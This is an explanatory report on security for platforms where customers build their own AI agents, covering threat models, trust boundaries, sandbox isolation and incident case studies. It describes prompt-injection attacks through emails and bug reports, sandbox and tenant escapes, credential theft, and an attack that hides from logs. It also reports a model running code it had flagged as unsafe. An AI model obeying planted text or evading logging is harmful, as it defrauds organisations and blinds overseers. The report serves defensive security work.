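# Security monitoring of platforms where users define their own AI agents: threat model, trust boundaries and what the operator can see

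## How platforms for user-defined agents work

A platform for user-defined agents is an online service where customers write instructions for an AI agent, give it tools and credentials, and leave it to run on the provider's machines. Examples include ChatGPT Workspace Agents, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which differ a good deal in how much the customer has to write. Customers use them mostly for office routines such as sorting requests, preparing reports and following up sales leads. Security monitoring of these platforms has become a subject of its own because the agents often have access to company email and records, and some run unattended on a schedule.

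An agent, in this setting, is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools until it has carried out a task. The model itself only generates text from text. Tools are ordinary software for actions such as searching a mailbox or adding a row to a database. At each turn of the loop, the software around the model sends it the instructions, the task and a short description of every available tool. The model outputs either a final answer or a request containing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software carries out the request, appends the result to the text and sends everything back for another turn. Because the model never accesses the mailbox directly, any check on an action has to be in the surrounding software or in the service the tool uses.

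### What the author configures

An accounts clerk at a wholesaler, for example, might spend the first hour of every day on supplier invoices. On the wholesaler's agent platform, the clerk could build an agent that runs every weekday at seven in the morning, reads the supplier emails, looks up the matching orders and drafts the payments. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar agent that the company's own accounting team built to prepare journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations at the end of each month.

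The agent definition is everything the clerk sets up. The parts below follow OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, and other platforms have most of them under other names.

- Instructions give the agent its job and its limits in plain language. The clerk's include the line "if the invoice matches the order, draft a payment".
- Tools are the actions open to the model: web search, running code, or functions on an outside server. Such servers commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for describing functions to a model.
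- Connectors are authorised links to outside services; OpenAI calls them apps. The clerk needs one each for the mailbox, the order database and the accounting system.
- Credentials settle whose access rights the agent has when it uses a connector.
- Knowledge files hold reference material, here the wholesaler's payment policy. Skills, a related part, are reusable instructions for a set procedure.
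- Memory lets the agent keep notes from one run to the next, for example that a certain supplier always sends its invoices in two parts.
- Approval settings fix which actions have to wait for a person to agree.
- Triggers and schedules start the agent: a time of day, a message in Slack (a workplace chat service), or a call from another program.

A connector gives an agent delegated access to another service. The clerk signs in to the mail service once and consents to the link, and the platform keeps a token, a string of characters that it presents with each later request. The agent can in principle open anything that the account behind the token can open. For each connector, OpenAI lets the author choose between an "end-user account", where each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, and an "agent-owned account", a shared connection that serves everyone. The clerk's agent runs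 at seven in the morning, when nobody is there to sign in, so the clerk uses a shared connection and links it to the clerk's own account because that is easiest. The agent then acts with its author's credentials. OpenAI advises using a service account instead, which belongs to no individual, and giving it only the access the job needs.

By default, an agent needs a person's approval before it changes anything in a connected service. The author can change this to "Never ask" or, for some apps, choose a setting for each action. An unattended run would stall while waiting for approval, so the clerk lets the agent create draft payments without asking. A person must still release the money in the accounting system.

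Authors can also constrain a connector, for instance by allowing the agent to send email only to addresses at one domain. The author describes the restriction in words, the builder turns it into a rule, and the author reviews the rule before saving it. These constraints limit what the agent can request but don't filter what comes back, so the agent receives the full contents of any email it is allowed to fetch.

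An agent's author may not have written its instructions. On Workspace Agents, the author usually starts by describing a job in a sentence or two, then ChatGPT drafts a plan and the author corrects it. The agent's definition can therefore contain a fair amount of text that the author has only skimmed.

### The parties

The clerk is the agent's author, or "maker" in Microsoft's terminology. The invoker is whoever or whatever starts the agent. On most mornings that is the schedule, but it could be another agent or a colleague who mentions the agent in Slack. The wholesaler is a tenant, a customer organisation whose data the platform's other customers should not be able to access. Its tenant administrator, probably someone in the IT department, sets policy for its agents and reads their logs.

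How much administrators can control varies by product. Workspace Agents has separate permissions for running agents, building them, publishing them to the company directory, and publishing them with shared connections. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), administrators also choose which connectors and actions are available, and can set workspace-wide limits on the values an action accepts. None of these controls requires anyone to read an agent's instructions before it goes live. Microsoft warns in the documentation for its security product Defender that low-code platforms let non-technical users build and deploy agents "without centralized security review or controls in place".

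The operator is the company that runs the platform, and the model provider is the company whose model the agent uses. For ChatGPT, both are OpenAI. On Copilot Studio, a single user message may pass through models from two companies, neither of which is the operator. When the security firm Pluto Security built test agents there and read their records, the model that planned each step was by default Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A built-in tool for one-off prompts used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and the tool that operates a web browser used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent's author can change each of these models separately.

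People with no account on the platform can also supply input to an agent. The wholesaler's suppliers don't know that the clerk's agent exists, but their emails go straight into it. Any of these people, including insiders, could be the attacker, and the threat model covers that possibility.

### Four kinds of platform

The products divide fairly well by who writes the code and where it runs.

| Kind | Who writes the code | Where it runs |
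|---|---|---|
| Public stores of custom chatbots (OpenAI's GPTs) | The operator. The author adds instructions and files, and sometimes a link to an outside program | Inside the operator's chat product; linked programs run on other companies' servers |
| Workspace builders (ChatGPT Workspace Agents) | The operator, plus whatever code the model writes during a run | The operator's cloud |
| Low-code business platforms (Copilot Studio, Agentforce) | The operator supplies ready-made blocks and the author joins them together | The operator's cloud, close to the customer's business records |
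| Hosting for agent code (Vertex AI Agent Engine, Bedrock AgentCore) | The customer's programmers, including the loop itself | The customer's program on the operator's machines |

Custom chatbots are the simplest of these and are being phased out in their present form. A GPT consists of instructions, example prompts, knowledge files, selected capabilities such as web search, and either apps or "actions", which are calls to an outside program that the author specifies. It keeps no memory between conversations. Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability on October 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Standard retirement is due on December 11, 2026, or February 11, 2027 for workspaces that have an approved deferral or run under FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration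 FAQ* says that public GPTs from affected Enterprise workspaces will also be retired, even for people who use them from a personal account. Google's custom chatbots, called Gems, became read-only for personal accounts on November 17 and disappear on December 17 (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*).

Plugins replace GPTs in ChatGPT. A plugin is a package of skills and connected apps that users install from a company directory or a public one, which GPTs also had. A GPT was a separate chatbot that a user chose to open or call up. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically whenever it seems relevant, and that users can have ChatGPT repeat a task on a schedule or, with some plugins, respond to an event such as a changed document. ChatGPT can therefore follow a stranger's instructions while connected to the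 user's own accounts, although each app still needs its own authorisation.

Workspace builders are newer. OpenAI launched Workspace Agents as a research preview on April 22, 2026 and has since made them generally available on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. They run on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which gives each agent a place to store files and run code. OpenAI has also added features that overlap with Workspace Agents. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list tasks that start when a Gmail or Slack message arrives (August 2026) and shared "team tasks" that use company connections (September 2026). An administrator who wants to list everything in the company that behaves like an agent therefore has to look in several places.

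Low-code platforms offer more components and so more ways to combine them. According to Pluto Security, a maker can build a Copilot Studio agent in an afternoon by choosing a model, outlining a few conversation topics, pointing the agent to a SharePoint site for reference, attaching an MCP server and publishing. One agent can also call another as a subagent. Salesforce's counterpart, Agentforce, works mainly with the customer records that companies keep in Salesforce.

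With code hosting, the customer's programmers write the agent's loop, often on top of an open-source framework, and can call any company's model. The operator supplies machines and supporting services. The agent's instructions may be anywhere in the customer's program, so the operator has no dedicated instructions field to read.

Vendors in this market launch and withdraw products quickly. OpenAI released Agent Builder, a visual canvas for connecting the steps of an agent's work, on October 6, 2025, according to AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder*. In June 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that it would shut the product down on November 30, 2026, and directed users to either a code library or Workspace Agents. Security research on a specific product can therefore outlast the product, so the type of platform is often a better guide than the product name to whether a finding still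 applies.

Adoption is hard to quantify. The nearest figure from an operator is the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which counts people who use OpenAI's products and does not measure how many have ever built an agent.

### One run, from trigger to result

The platform's scheduler starts the clerk's agent at seven. The platform loads the current version of the definition and assembles the opening text from OpenAI's standing instructions, the clerk's instructions, the tool descriptions and any notes from memory. It sends this text to the model, whose first output is a request to search the mailbox for messages since yesterday.

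The platform checks that request against the administrator's policy and the clerk's constraints. The mail connector attaches the token, and the mail service separately checks that the account may read the messages. It returns three emails: two newsletters and an invoice for £1,840 from a packaging firm, with a spreadsheet of 46 items attached. The platform adds all three to the text it sends to the model.

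To check the total, the model writes a short script, which the platform runs in a sandbox. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to contain any damage from faulty or hostile code. It typically has its own files, a time limit and little or no network access. How well it contains damage depends on how the operator built it, and on a shared platform a neighboring sandbox may be running another customer's code. In this example, the script prints 1,840 and stops.

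The model next requests the purchase order, and the order connector returns it. The amounts agree and the warehouse has marked the goods as received, so the model requests a draft payment. Because this action changes something, the platform checks the approval setting. Drafts need no approval, so the platform lets the accounting connector create one. On the fifth and last turn, the model writes a two-line summary for the clerk, and the run ends. The platform keeps some record of these steps, but who can read it is a separate question. At nine the clerk opens the accounting system, reviews the draft and releases the money.

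### Plain language as the program

The packaging firm's email and the clerk's instructions both reached the model as text. Developers train models to give the instructions more weight, but this separation is less strict than the one a well-built database keeps between commands and data. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in an agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. A dishonest supplier might add a paragraph to an invoice telling the agent to use a different bank account, and if the model complies, the clerk will find a draft payment to that account. OpenAI says only that built-in safeguards "help" its agents keep to their instructions when they encounter such content.

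Email is only one of the ways text can reach an agent. Pluto Security counted five channels through which text reaches the planning model of a Copilot Studio agent. One is the user's message. The remaining four carry text that doesn't come from the user: replies from web addresses the maker has configured, a subagent's instructions, MCP servers' descriptions of their own tools, and knowledge sources, which can include the public web.

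In an ordinary online service, such as a payroll system, the operator writes the program and the customer supplies data. The operator can test the program before release and knows roughly what normal use looks like. Cloud hosting services run programs that customers wrote, but those programs are in programming languages, which have fixed meanings that software can analyse. On an agent platform, the customer's plain-language text is in effect the program. It has no formal grammar to check, it may lead to different actions on different days, and what it does depends partly on what the agent reads. An honest clerk might write "If the invoice matches the order, draft a payment", but so might a fraudster who had planted false orders in the database.

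## The threat model: who can attack whom

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, how, and what they could reach. Customers write the agents on these platforms, so the attacker may be an agent's author, and the victims may be colleagues who run it because it looks useful.

### Adversaries and targets

The table pairs five kinds of adversary with the people and systems they could affect, leaving out pairs with no obvious motive or means. The last rows cover the careless author, who can cause harm by accident and who creates many of the openings that the adversaries use.

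| Source of risk | Target | Means and goal |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious author | Invoker | Publishes a useful-looking agent that copies whatever people type into it or connect to it |
| | Author's own organisation | Sends company records out through a connector, or uses an administrator's run to gain extra access rights |
| | Other tenants | Writes tool code that tries to leave the sandbox and read neighbours' files or tokens |
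| | Platform | Looks for the operator's own credentials, or uses its machines for unrelated work such as mining cryptocurrency |
| | Third parties | Sends fraudulent messages from the operator's network, which hides the sender |
| Outsider who plants text or links | Invoker | Hides instructions in a document so that the agent gives a false answer or a harmful link |
| | Author's organisation | Emails the agent, to extract records or redirect a payment |
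| | Platform | Plants text that makes an agent run commands on the operator's machines |
| | Third parties | Uses a hijacked agent to deceive customers or suppliers who trust its messages |
| Another tenant | Author's organisation | Exploits weak isolation to read its data, or offers it a poisoned template or tool |
| | Platform | Starts so many runs that everyone's agents stall |
| Colleague with limited rights | Author's organisation | Asks a shared agent for records that the colleague can't open directly |
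| | Invoker | Edits a file the agent relies on, so that other staff get altered results |
| Insider at the operator | All tenants | Reads stored traces or uses connector tokens to get at customers' data |
| | Platform | Switches off a check or a log to hide misuse |
| Careless author | Invoker | Stores colleagues' personal details in a private mailbox without telling them |
| | Author's own organisation | Connects an account with full access and shares the agent widely |
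| | Third parties | Lets an agent email customers unchecked, and it sends them confidential information |

Several of these pairs come from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Its *Top 10 Risk for Citizen Development* covers software built by people who are not professional programmers. In one scenario, an analyst who wants sales figures gives an app permission to read and write everything in the customer database. A teammate copies the app for another purpose. The analyst later changes jobs, but the workflows still run on the analyst's account, and an attacker who finds them can alter or copy any customer record. In another scenario, the app's author is the attacker. The app runs with the identity of whoever opens it, and when an administrator does, it quietly raises the author's privileges.

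An outsider can reach the operator's machines, as IBM Research showed in a 2025 test of an assistant that fixes bugs on the code-hosting site GitHub (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). The attacker in the test could only read a project's code and post bug reports. The attacker hid instructions in a report, and when the project's owner asked the assistant to look at it, the assistant ran the attacker's commands on its host machine.

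### Trust boundaries in the clerk's agent

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights, so something has to check them there. The clerk's invoice agent has six, and a second agent at the wholesaler would add another.

- Invoker to agent. A colleague in the warehouse mentions the agent in Slack and asks what a supplier charges. The platform should check who is asking, whether that person may run this agent, and whether they could see the answer without it.
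- Outside content to agent. The packaging firm's email arrives. The mail service can check the sender's address, but no check can reliably establish that the text is harmless. The platform should therefore mark the email as data and restrict what the agent may do after reading it.
- Agent to tool. The model requests a draft payment of £1,840. Besides confirming that the agent may create drafts, the software should compare the bank account in the request with the one on file for that supplier.
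- Agent to agent. Suppose a stock-control agent asks the clerk's agent for delivery dates. The platform should verify which agent sent the message and that nobody altered it, and should give the request only the rights of whoever started the stock agent. This boundary can be thin. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, found that Agentverse, a hosting service with more than 36,000 registered agents, kept passwords and other secrets for each account and had no separate store for each agent.
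- Tenant to tenant. A rival wholesaler may use the same platform. The platform should check every read of a file, memory, log or token against the tenant that owns it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives each user session on AgentCore its own small virtual machine.
- Customer code to the operator's infrastructure. The model's script for adding up the invoice runs on the operator's machine. Because a stranger's email may have shaped that script, the operator should treat it as hostile and keep it away from internal networks and credentials.
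- Operator to model provider. Where these are separate companies, the text of all three emails may leave the operator. The operator should send only what the task needs and settle by contract how long the provider keeps it. It should also check whatever comes back, since the model's output is only a request for action.

Ordinary software can enforce most of these checks because they compare an identity or a value with a record. No such record exists for the boundary between outside content and the agent, so the other boundaries have to hold even when an attacker's text reaches the agent.

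### The confused deputy

The clerk's agent works with authority from several people. Its tokens come from the clerk, its task may come from a colleague, and some of the text it reads comes from suppliers, who should have no authority. Hardy named this kind of problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

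Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify to the operating system whose authority it was using for each write. Its code was correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer could have given the compiler only a file that the customer was entitled to write.

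Each time an agent's author adds a connector, they grant the agent a new permission, as the system programmers did at Tymshare. If the clerk connects the folder of supplier contracts so that the agent can check prices, the warehouse colleague can now ask the agent about contracts they can't open themselves. The agent's instructions haven't changed, so the clerk has little reason to reread them. Even the system programmers at Tymshare missed the consequence of the permission they granted.

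Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply to a language model. His compiler's code already distinguished the statistics from the customer's output. A model infers whose request it is serving from its input, some of which an attacker may have written, so the software around the model has to keep track of this instead. That is more difficult when agents pass tasks to one another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token. When the assistant hands a task to a coordinating agent with few rights of its own, the token leaks to that agent too. An attacker can then get the coordinating agent to make a private code repository public.

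### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quick way to spot agents from which an outsider can steal data. These agents combine three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent to find the private data and send it out, which fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities.

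The clerk's mailbox gives the agent two of the three, because it holds company correspondence and accepts mail from anyone. At first the agent has no obvious way to send data out, although Willison counts even a link that a user might click as one. Then the clerk, to avoid having to chase suppliers about wrong amounts, lets the agent reply to them directly, and it has all three. Limiting replies to the wholesaler's own domain would stop the agent from writing to suppliers. Each of these choices is reasonable by itself, and the risk is visible only in the full list of tools.

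When a vendor chooses the tools, its engineers can review the list once and fix it for everyone. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this kind that researchers had found in their products, usually by blocking the outgoing route. When people combine tools themselves on a hosted platform, the operator still carries out the agent's requests and can refuse them. Willison therefore goes too far, at least for these platforms, when he tells such people that "there's nothing those vendors can do to protect you". In June 2026 OpenAI began releasing Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests by fixed rules. OpenAI's security chief said the mode wasn't meant for everyone because it removes some functionality. Authors like the clerk, who added the outgoing route on purpose, will often want to keep it.

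There is now some evidence that better models and automatic checks can stop these attacks without removing a capability. Willison (2026) discusses a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Auto mode approves or blocks actions without asking the user. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted any version of auto mode could catch. The result also may not carry over to a clerk's combination of mailbox, order database and accounting system, because Anthropic designed Claude Code's safeguards for one kind of work.

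Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can't send data out passes his test but can still be a confused deputy. For example, a supplier can get it to put a different bank account into a draft payment, which does the harm inside the wholesaler's own accounting system.

### How OWASP and the providers divide the duties

On December 9, 2025, OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most serious risks to systems built on agents. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts for the list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) present the entries as responses to real incidents, but they name a specific case for only six of the ten.

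The entries describe failures but don't specify who should prevent them. Sotiropoulos's summary sorts the countermeasures into prevention and detection, but mixes tasks for different parties. Sandboxing is usually the operator's job, while the warning against broad privileges applies to whoever configures the agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* matches the entries to controls in Copilot Studio and in Agent 365, a product that a customer's IT and security staff use to supervise agents.

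| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Microsoft's control |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack (ASI01) | Planted text gives the agent a new objective | Security staff watch for prompt injection |
| Tool misuse (ASI02) | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | The platform offers only predefined actions; security staff watch for misuse |
| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | The agent inherits more authority than its task needs | IT staff set access policies |
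| Supply chain (ASI04) | A third-party tool, template or agent is hostile | The platform limits outside components; security staff look for weaknesses |
| Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | The agent runs code that an attacker shaped | The platform offers only predefined actions |
| Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | False notes steer later runs | No specific control, though Microsoft links to a fuller mapping |
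| Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) | An attacker forges or alters messages | Staff can restrict or disable an agent |
| Cascading failures (ASI08) | One error spreads through connected agents | Staff can restrict or disable an agent |
| Exploitation of human trust (ASI09) | A confident summary persuades someone to approve harm | Data controls detect risky interactions |
| Rogue agents (ASI10) | The agent departs from its purpose | The agent can't change its own logic unless someone republishes it |

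Some of these controls address their risks better than others. Disabling an agent limits the damage from a forged message but does not reveal the forgery. The republishing rule stops a hijacked agent from giving itself new tools, but a malicious author can republish the agent.

Outside assessments of the OWASP list are mixed. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls it practical but narrow, and hard to turn into specific controls, though Cisco was presenting its own framework. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) matched each of 451 recorded incidents to at least one OWASP code, but these were only the incidents within OWASP's scope, so the result can't show what the list leaves out.

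Cloud providers use "shared responsibility" statements to divide security work between themselves and their customers. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. For AgentCore's ready-made agent loop, AWS takes responsibility for isolating sessions and patching the operating system. Any authenticated caller can reach every tool the customer has configured, so AWS makes the customer responsible for deciding who may call the agent and for validating what they send. If the customer runs an agent with full administrator rights on its machine, AWS also holds the customer responsible for what the agent does there.

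Microsoft says security duties usually lie with "whoever performs the tasks". Some duties are shared, with the customer choosing the settings and Microsoft enforcing them. Even with ready-made software such as Copilot, the customer is responsible for managing how people use the service and securing the data they put into it.

### When the author is not a developer

This division works reasonably well on AgentCore, where the customer's programmers write the agent and can be expected to know about input validation. But Microsoft's *Application Card* for Copilot Studio lists business analysts among the people intended to write agents. Under Microsoft's rule, an analyst who picks a connector is responsible for judging what it exposes, yet may never have heard of prompt injection.

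The statements also treat the customer as a single party. At the wholesaler, the clerk chooses the agent's tools, but the tenant administrator is responsible for the result, often without having seen the agent. Low-code apps had this problem before agents did. According to *Why So Many Security Experts Are Concerned About Low-Code/No-Code Apps* (2022), a maker could leak data through a private app while the administrator knew only that the app existed.

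OWASP's citizen development list advises security teams to assume "blind trust", meaning that app authors will accept whatever the platform generates or offers by default. It therefore recommends safe defaults that are hard to switch off and automatic review before an app goes live. Eykholt and colleagues similarly argue that the risks now exceed the expertise of typical developers as well as users, and they call for ready-made protections such as hardened sandboxes.

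Asking a person to approve each risky action doesn't solve the problem either. The testers' hidden instructions didn't appear on the page that the user of IBM's GitHub assistant saw, though the team behind the assistant had reasoned that a user who sent it a bug report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". In a study by Anthropic that Willison describes, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the figure to support its automatic alternative, which it said would have blocked 89% of those commands. Even so, a clerk seems unlikely to do much better than the developers.

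The providers' division of responsibility thus works for infrastructure but not for the author's choices of tools, credentials and approvals. The operator or the tenant administrator has to make most of those choices instead, the operator through its defaults and the administrator through policy. The author can still tell them what the agent is for, which neither of them knows.

### Attacks that depend on who wrote the agent

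Many attacks would work just as well if the operator's own engineers had written the agent. Prompt injection is the main example. In the EchoLeak attack, text hidden in an email could make Microsoft's own Copilot leak data using the victim's permissions. Memory poisoning and forged messages between agents don't depend on who wrote the agent either, although a careless choice of tools can make all of these attacks more damaging.

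Other attacks are possible only because customers write the agents. An author can build an agent for fraud, or set a trap for an administrator who runs it. Colleagues can use the author's access rights through a shared agent. An author who may supply tool code can attack the sandbox without having to manipulate a model.

OWASP's agentic list doesn't cover deliberately harmful agents well. The Agent Incident Registry records a goal hijack only when an attacker's content redirects an agent, and an agent built to do harm doesn't need redirecting. Such an agent also isn't "rogue" in OWASP's sense, because it hasn't departed from its intended goals. It fits best under supply chain risks, once another customer has installed it. Eykholt and colleagues tested a platform for user-designed agents but left deliberately malicious ones out of scope because, they argued, these don't reveal a flaw in the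 platform.

If an outsider hijacks the clerk's agent, an operator trying to detect the attack can compare the agent's behaviour with the clerk's instructions, which still describe what it should have done. A fraudulent author's agent does what its instructions describe, so the operator has to judge its purpose from other evidence, such as which tools the author combined, who runs the agent and where its data goes.

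## Keeping one customer's agent code away from others

The operator can run all customer code as if it were hostile, whatever its author intends, so that a bad agent can reach only what its author could already reach. Suppose the rival wholesaler writes a custom Python tool that searches for other customers' files. What the tool finds depends on how many layers of isolation separate the two companies and what each layer blocks.

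### Layers of isolation

The weakest form of isolation is the process, a running program with its own memory. The operating system stops one customer's process from reading the memory of another's, but both may still be able to open the same files and use the same network connection. A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other programs on the machine. Containers on one machine still share a kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every request for a file or a connection. A kernel bug or a careless setting can therefore let code in one container get into another. Operators reduce this risk by filtering which requests a container may make.

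A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it needs a second flaw in the software that simulates the hardware. AgentCore uses Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* says that each session gets its own processor share, memory and files, and that AWS destroys the machine and wipes the memory when the session ends. A microVM protects customers from one another but does not protect them from the operator, which confidential computing aims to do.

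None of these layers limits what code does with access it already has. For example, any program inside an AgentCore microVM can get the agent's cloud credentials from the metadata service, a local address that supplies settings and credentials. Two more layers limit the damage. A separate cloud project (an account in AWS) has its own identities, storage and logs, so a token stolen in one project normally gives no access to another. An egress filter allows outgoing traffic only to approved destinations, which makes it harder to steal data or control the code remotely. Data can still be stolen through an approved destination that accepts data from anyone.

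### Session, agent, project or tenant

The operator also has to decide how much to put in each isolated environment. Isolating each tenant keeps the rival away from the wholesaler, but all the wholesaler's agents share an environment, so a colleague's badly built agent could read the clerk's invoices. Isolating each project divides things further, since one customer can have several projects, but agents within a project still share an environment. Isolating each agent protects the invoice agent from its neighbours, but files from one invoker's run may remain for the next invoker to find. Isolating each session gives every run or conversation a clean machine. Smaller units cost more because the operator has to start more machines and save any work that should outlast them.

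AWS runs each AgentCore session in its own microVM. Microsoft does much the same for hosted agents in its Foundry service, according to InfoQ (2026), and adds home directories that are saved when a session goes idle and restored when it resumes. These saved files need their own access check because the virtual machine no longer protects them once they are in storage.

AgentCore can also run agents on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's own account, where the isolation boundary is easier to get wrong. Each session has its own machine, but several agents can share a session. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that neither containers nor processes form a security boundary on these machines, and that any code running there can read every agent's credentials. Agents that share a session must therefore trust one another completely.

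Giving each session a clean machine helps only if each request goes to the right session. AWS checks that a session's identifier has the right format but does not check that it belongs to the caller. Many customers build a service that calls AgentCore under a single identity on behalf of all its users. If that service accepts a session identifier from a user's browser, one user can supply another user's identifier and enter that person's session. AWS tells customers to record who owns each session on their own servers or, for high-security uses, to give each user or group a separate identity. It also suggests searching its audit log for an identity that enters a session created by a different one. The attack works when all the users share an identity, so that search won't find it.

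Code that the model writes during a run may need an even smaller isolation unit. In marketing for a separate microVM service, AWS points out that generated code can read the agent's credentials and memory if it runs in the same environment as the agent. In the clerk's case, the script that adds up the invoice would run in its own virtual machine, without the tokens for the mailbox and the accounting system.

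### IBM's test of an agent-design platform

Eykholt and colleagues ran two penetration tests in 2025, the second on a platform with few of these layers. Its operator had added a feature to an AI service that let users assemble agents from ready-made tools and publish them at a public web address. The testers acted as an ordinary user.

Users could write their own tools by describing the inputs and supplying Python code, which the platform ran on its own machines without restriction. The platform also had a tool for running code that the model wrote. When the testers asked for code that would give an outside computer control of the machine, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then ran it anyway. The testers could run custom tools without the model, because a debugging page ran any tool with any input its author chose, so the model's safety training couldn't stop that code.

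The code ran in a container with open access to the internet, little filtering of requests to the kernel, and access to sensitive resources on the host machine. The testers found security certificates and the addresses of internal services inside the container, which could have helped them extend their attack. Files also persisted between containers, so one user could have obtained files left by another user's run. Eykholt and colleagues describe this as a risk and don't report taking any real customer's data.

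The developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the feature as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent to serious use. That would be reasonable for software on the user's own computer, but on shared machines the user who leaves out the safeguards may be the attacker.

The testers' other target, the GitHub assistant, also had a weak container. Its developers allowed only approved commands, but two of those commands have little-known options that run other commands. Once the testers had control, they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other code projects registered with the assistant. This came closer to giving one customer access to another's data than anything they found on the design platform.

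Eykholt and colleagues reviewed both tests and also found that the existing monitoring had raised no alarm. A development team had relied on cloud infrastructure that already hosted ordinary applications and had software to detect unusual behaviour. That software focused on outside addresses, but the agent's actions came from trusted internal services. The agents' own steps (the model's reasoning, the action and the result) weren't always logged. Conventional logs recorded what an agent did to the machine, but the developers seldom blocked an action before it happened, for fear of slowing the agent down.

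Detection rules have to treat traffic from an agent's sandbox as untrusted, even though the sandbox is inside the operator's network. Collecting more logs is not enough on its own. Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agent code under accounts with minimal rights, removing leftover secrets from containers, and allowing outgoing connections only to explicitly approved destinations.

### Rogue Agent

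Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building customer-service chatbots, isolated agent code by project, but the security firm Varonis found a way for one agent to take over the others in its project. Developers can add short pieces of Python, called Code Blocks, to an agent's Playbooks, which set out how it should handle a conversation. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that Google ran the Code Blocks of every agent in a project in one shared environment, which customers could neither inspect nor configure.

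A system file in that environment added setup code to each Code Block and ran the result. Code Blocks had permission to overwrite this file, so an attacker who could edit the Playbooks of a single agent could add a block that replaced it with a malicious copy. That copy then ran whenever any agent in the project used a Code Block. It could read the whole conversation, send it to an outside server, and make the chatbot send any reply the attacker chose, such as a request to log in again. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so that the agent looked normal in Google's console while the malicious file kept running.

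This breach crossed from one agent to others in the same Google Cloud project, not from one customer to another, and Varonis tested it only in its own environment. The Hacker News adds that the attacker needed edit rights, so the likely culprit would be an insider or someone using a stolen developer account. But administrators could grant those rights for a single agent and had good reason to expect the limit to hold. At the wholesaler, a temp who managed the opening-hours chatbot could have read what customers typed into the refunds chatbot.

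An attacker could exploit two related flaws without replacing the file. Google Cloud sells customers a data perimeter, which its *Using VPC Service Controls* describes as a boundary that stops sensitive data from moving to unauthorised places. Code Blocks ran outside the customer's perimeter with open internet access, so they could send data anywhere. A Code Block could also get a token for a Google-owned account from the metadata service. The account had few rights, but Varonis argued that attackers could have used it to move into Google's own project if Google had ever given it more.

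Customers had little chance of noticing the attack because Google's logging service recorded neither the overwritten file nor the code inside it. They could see the edit that started it, including who had changed a Playbook and from what address, and sometimes an error message from a malicious block that failed.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and fully fixed the flaw in June. A Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* that the company knew of no customer compromise and that customers needed to do nothing. Varonis still advises customers to review past Playbook edits, and says Google does too. The review seems worth doing because the logs could not have shown the main step of the attack, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence that no customer was compromised.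 Dialogflow also had a separate flaw, patched on March 15, 2026, that could have let some users take over a whole project by importing a malicious Playbook, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026).

AWS warns that an agent with full administrator rights on one of AgentCore's ordinary virtual machines can stop the log-collection components that run beside it, so its logs may be incomplete. AWS can still shut the machine down from outside.

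### The AgentCore sandbox and DNS

AgentCore's Code Interpreter, the tool in which agents run generated code, had much stronger isolation than either of those platforms. Each session has its own microVM. No report described here includes a way to get from one customer's session into another's, but the egress filter had a weakness.

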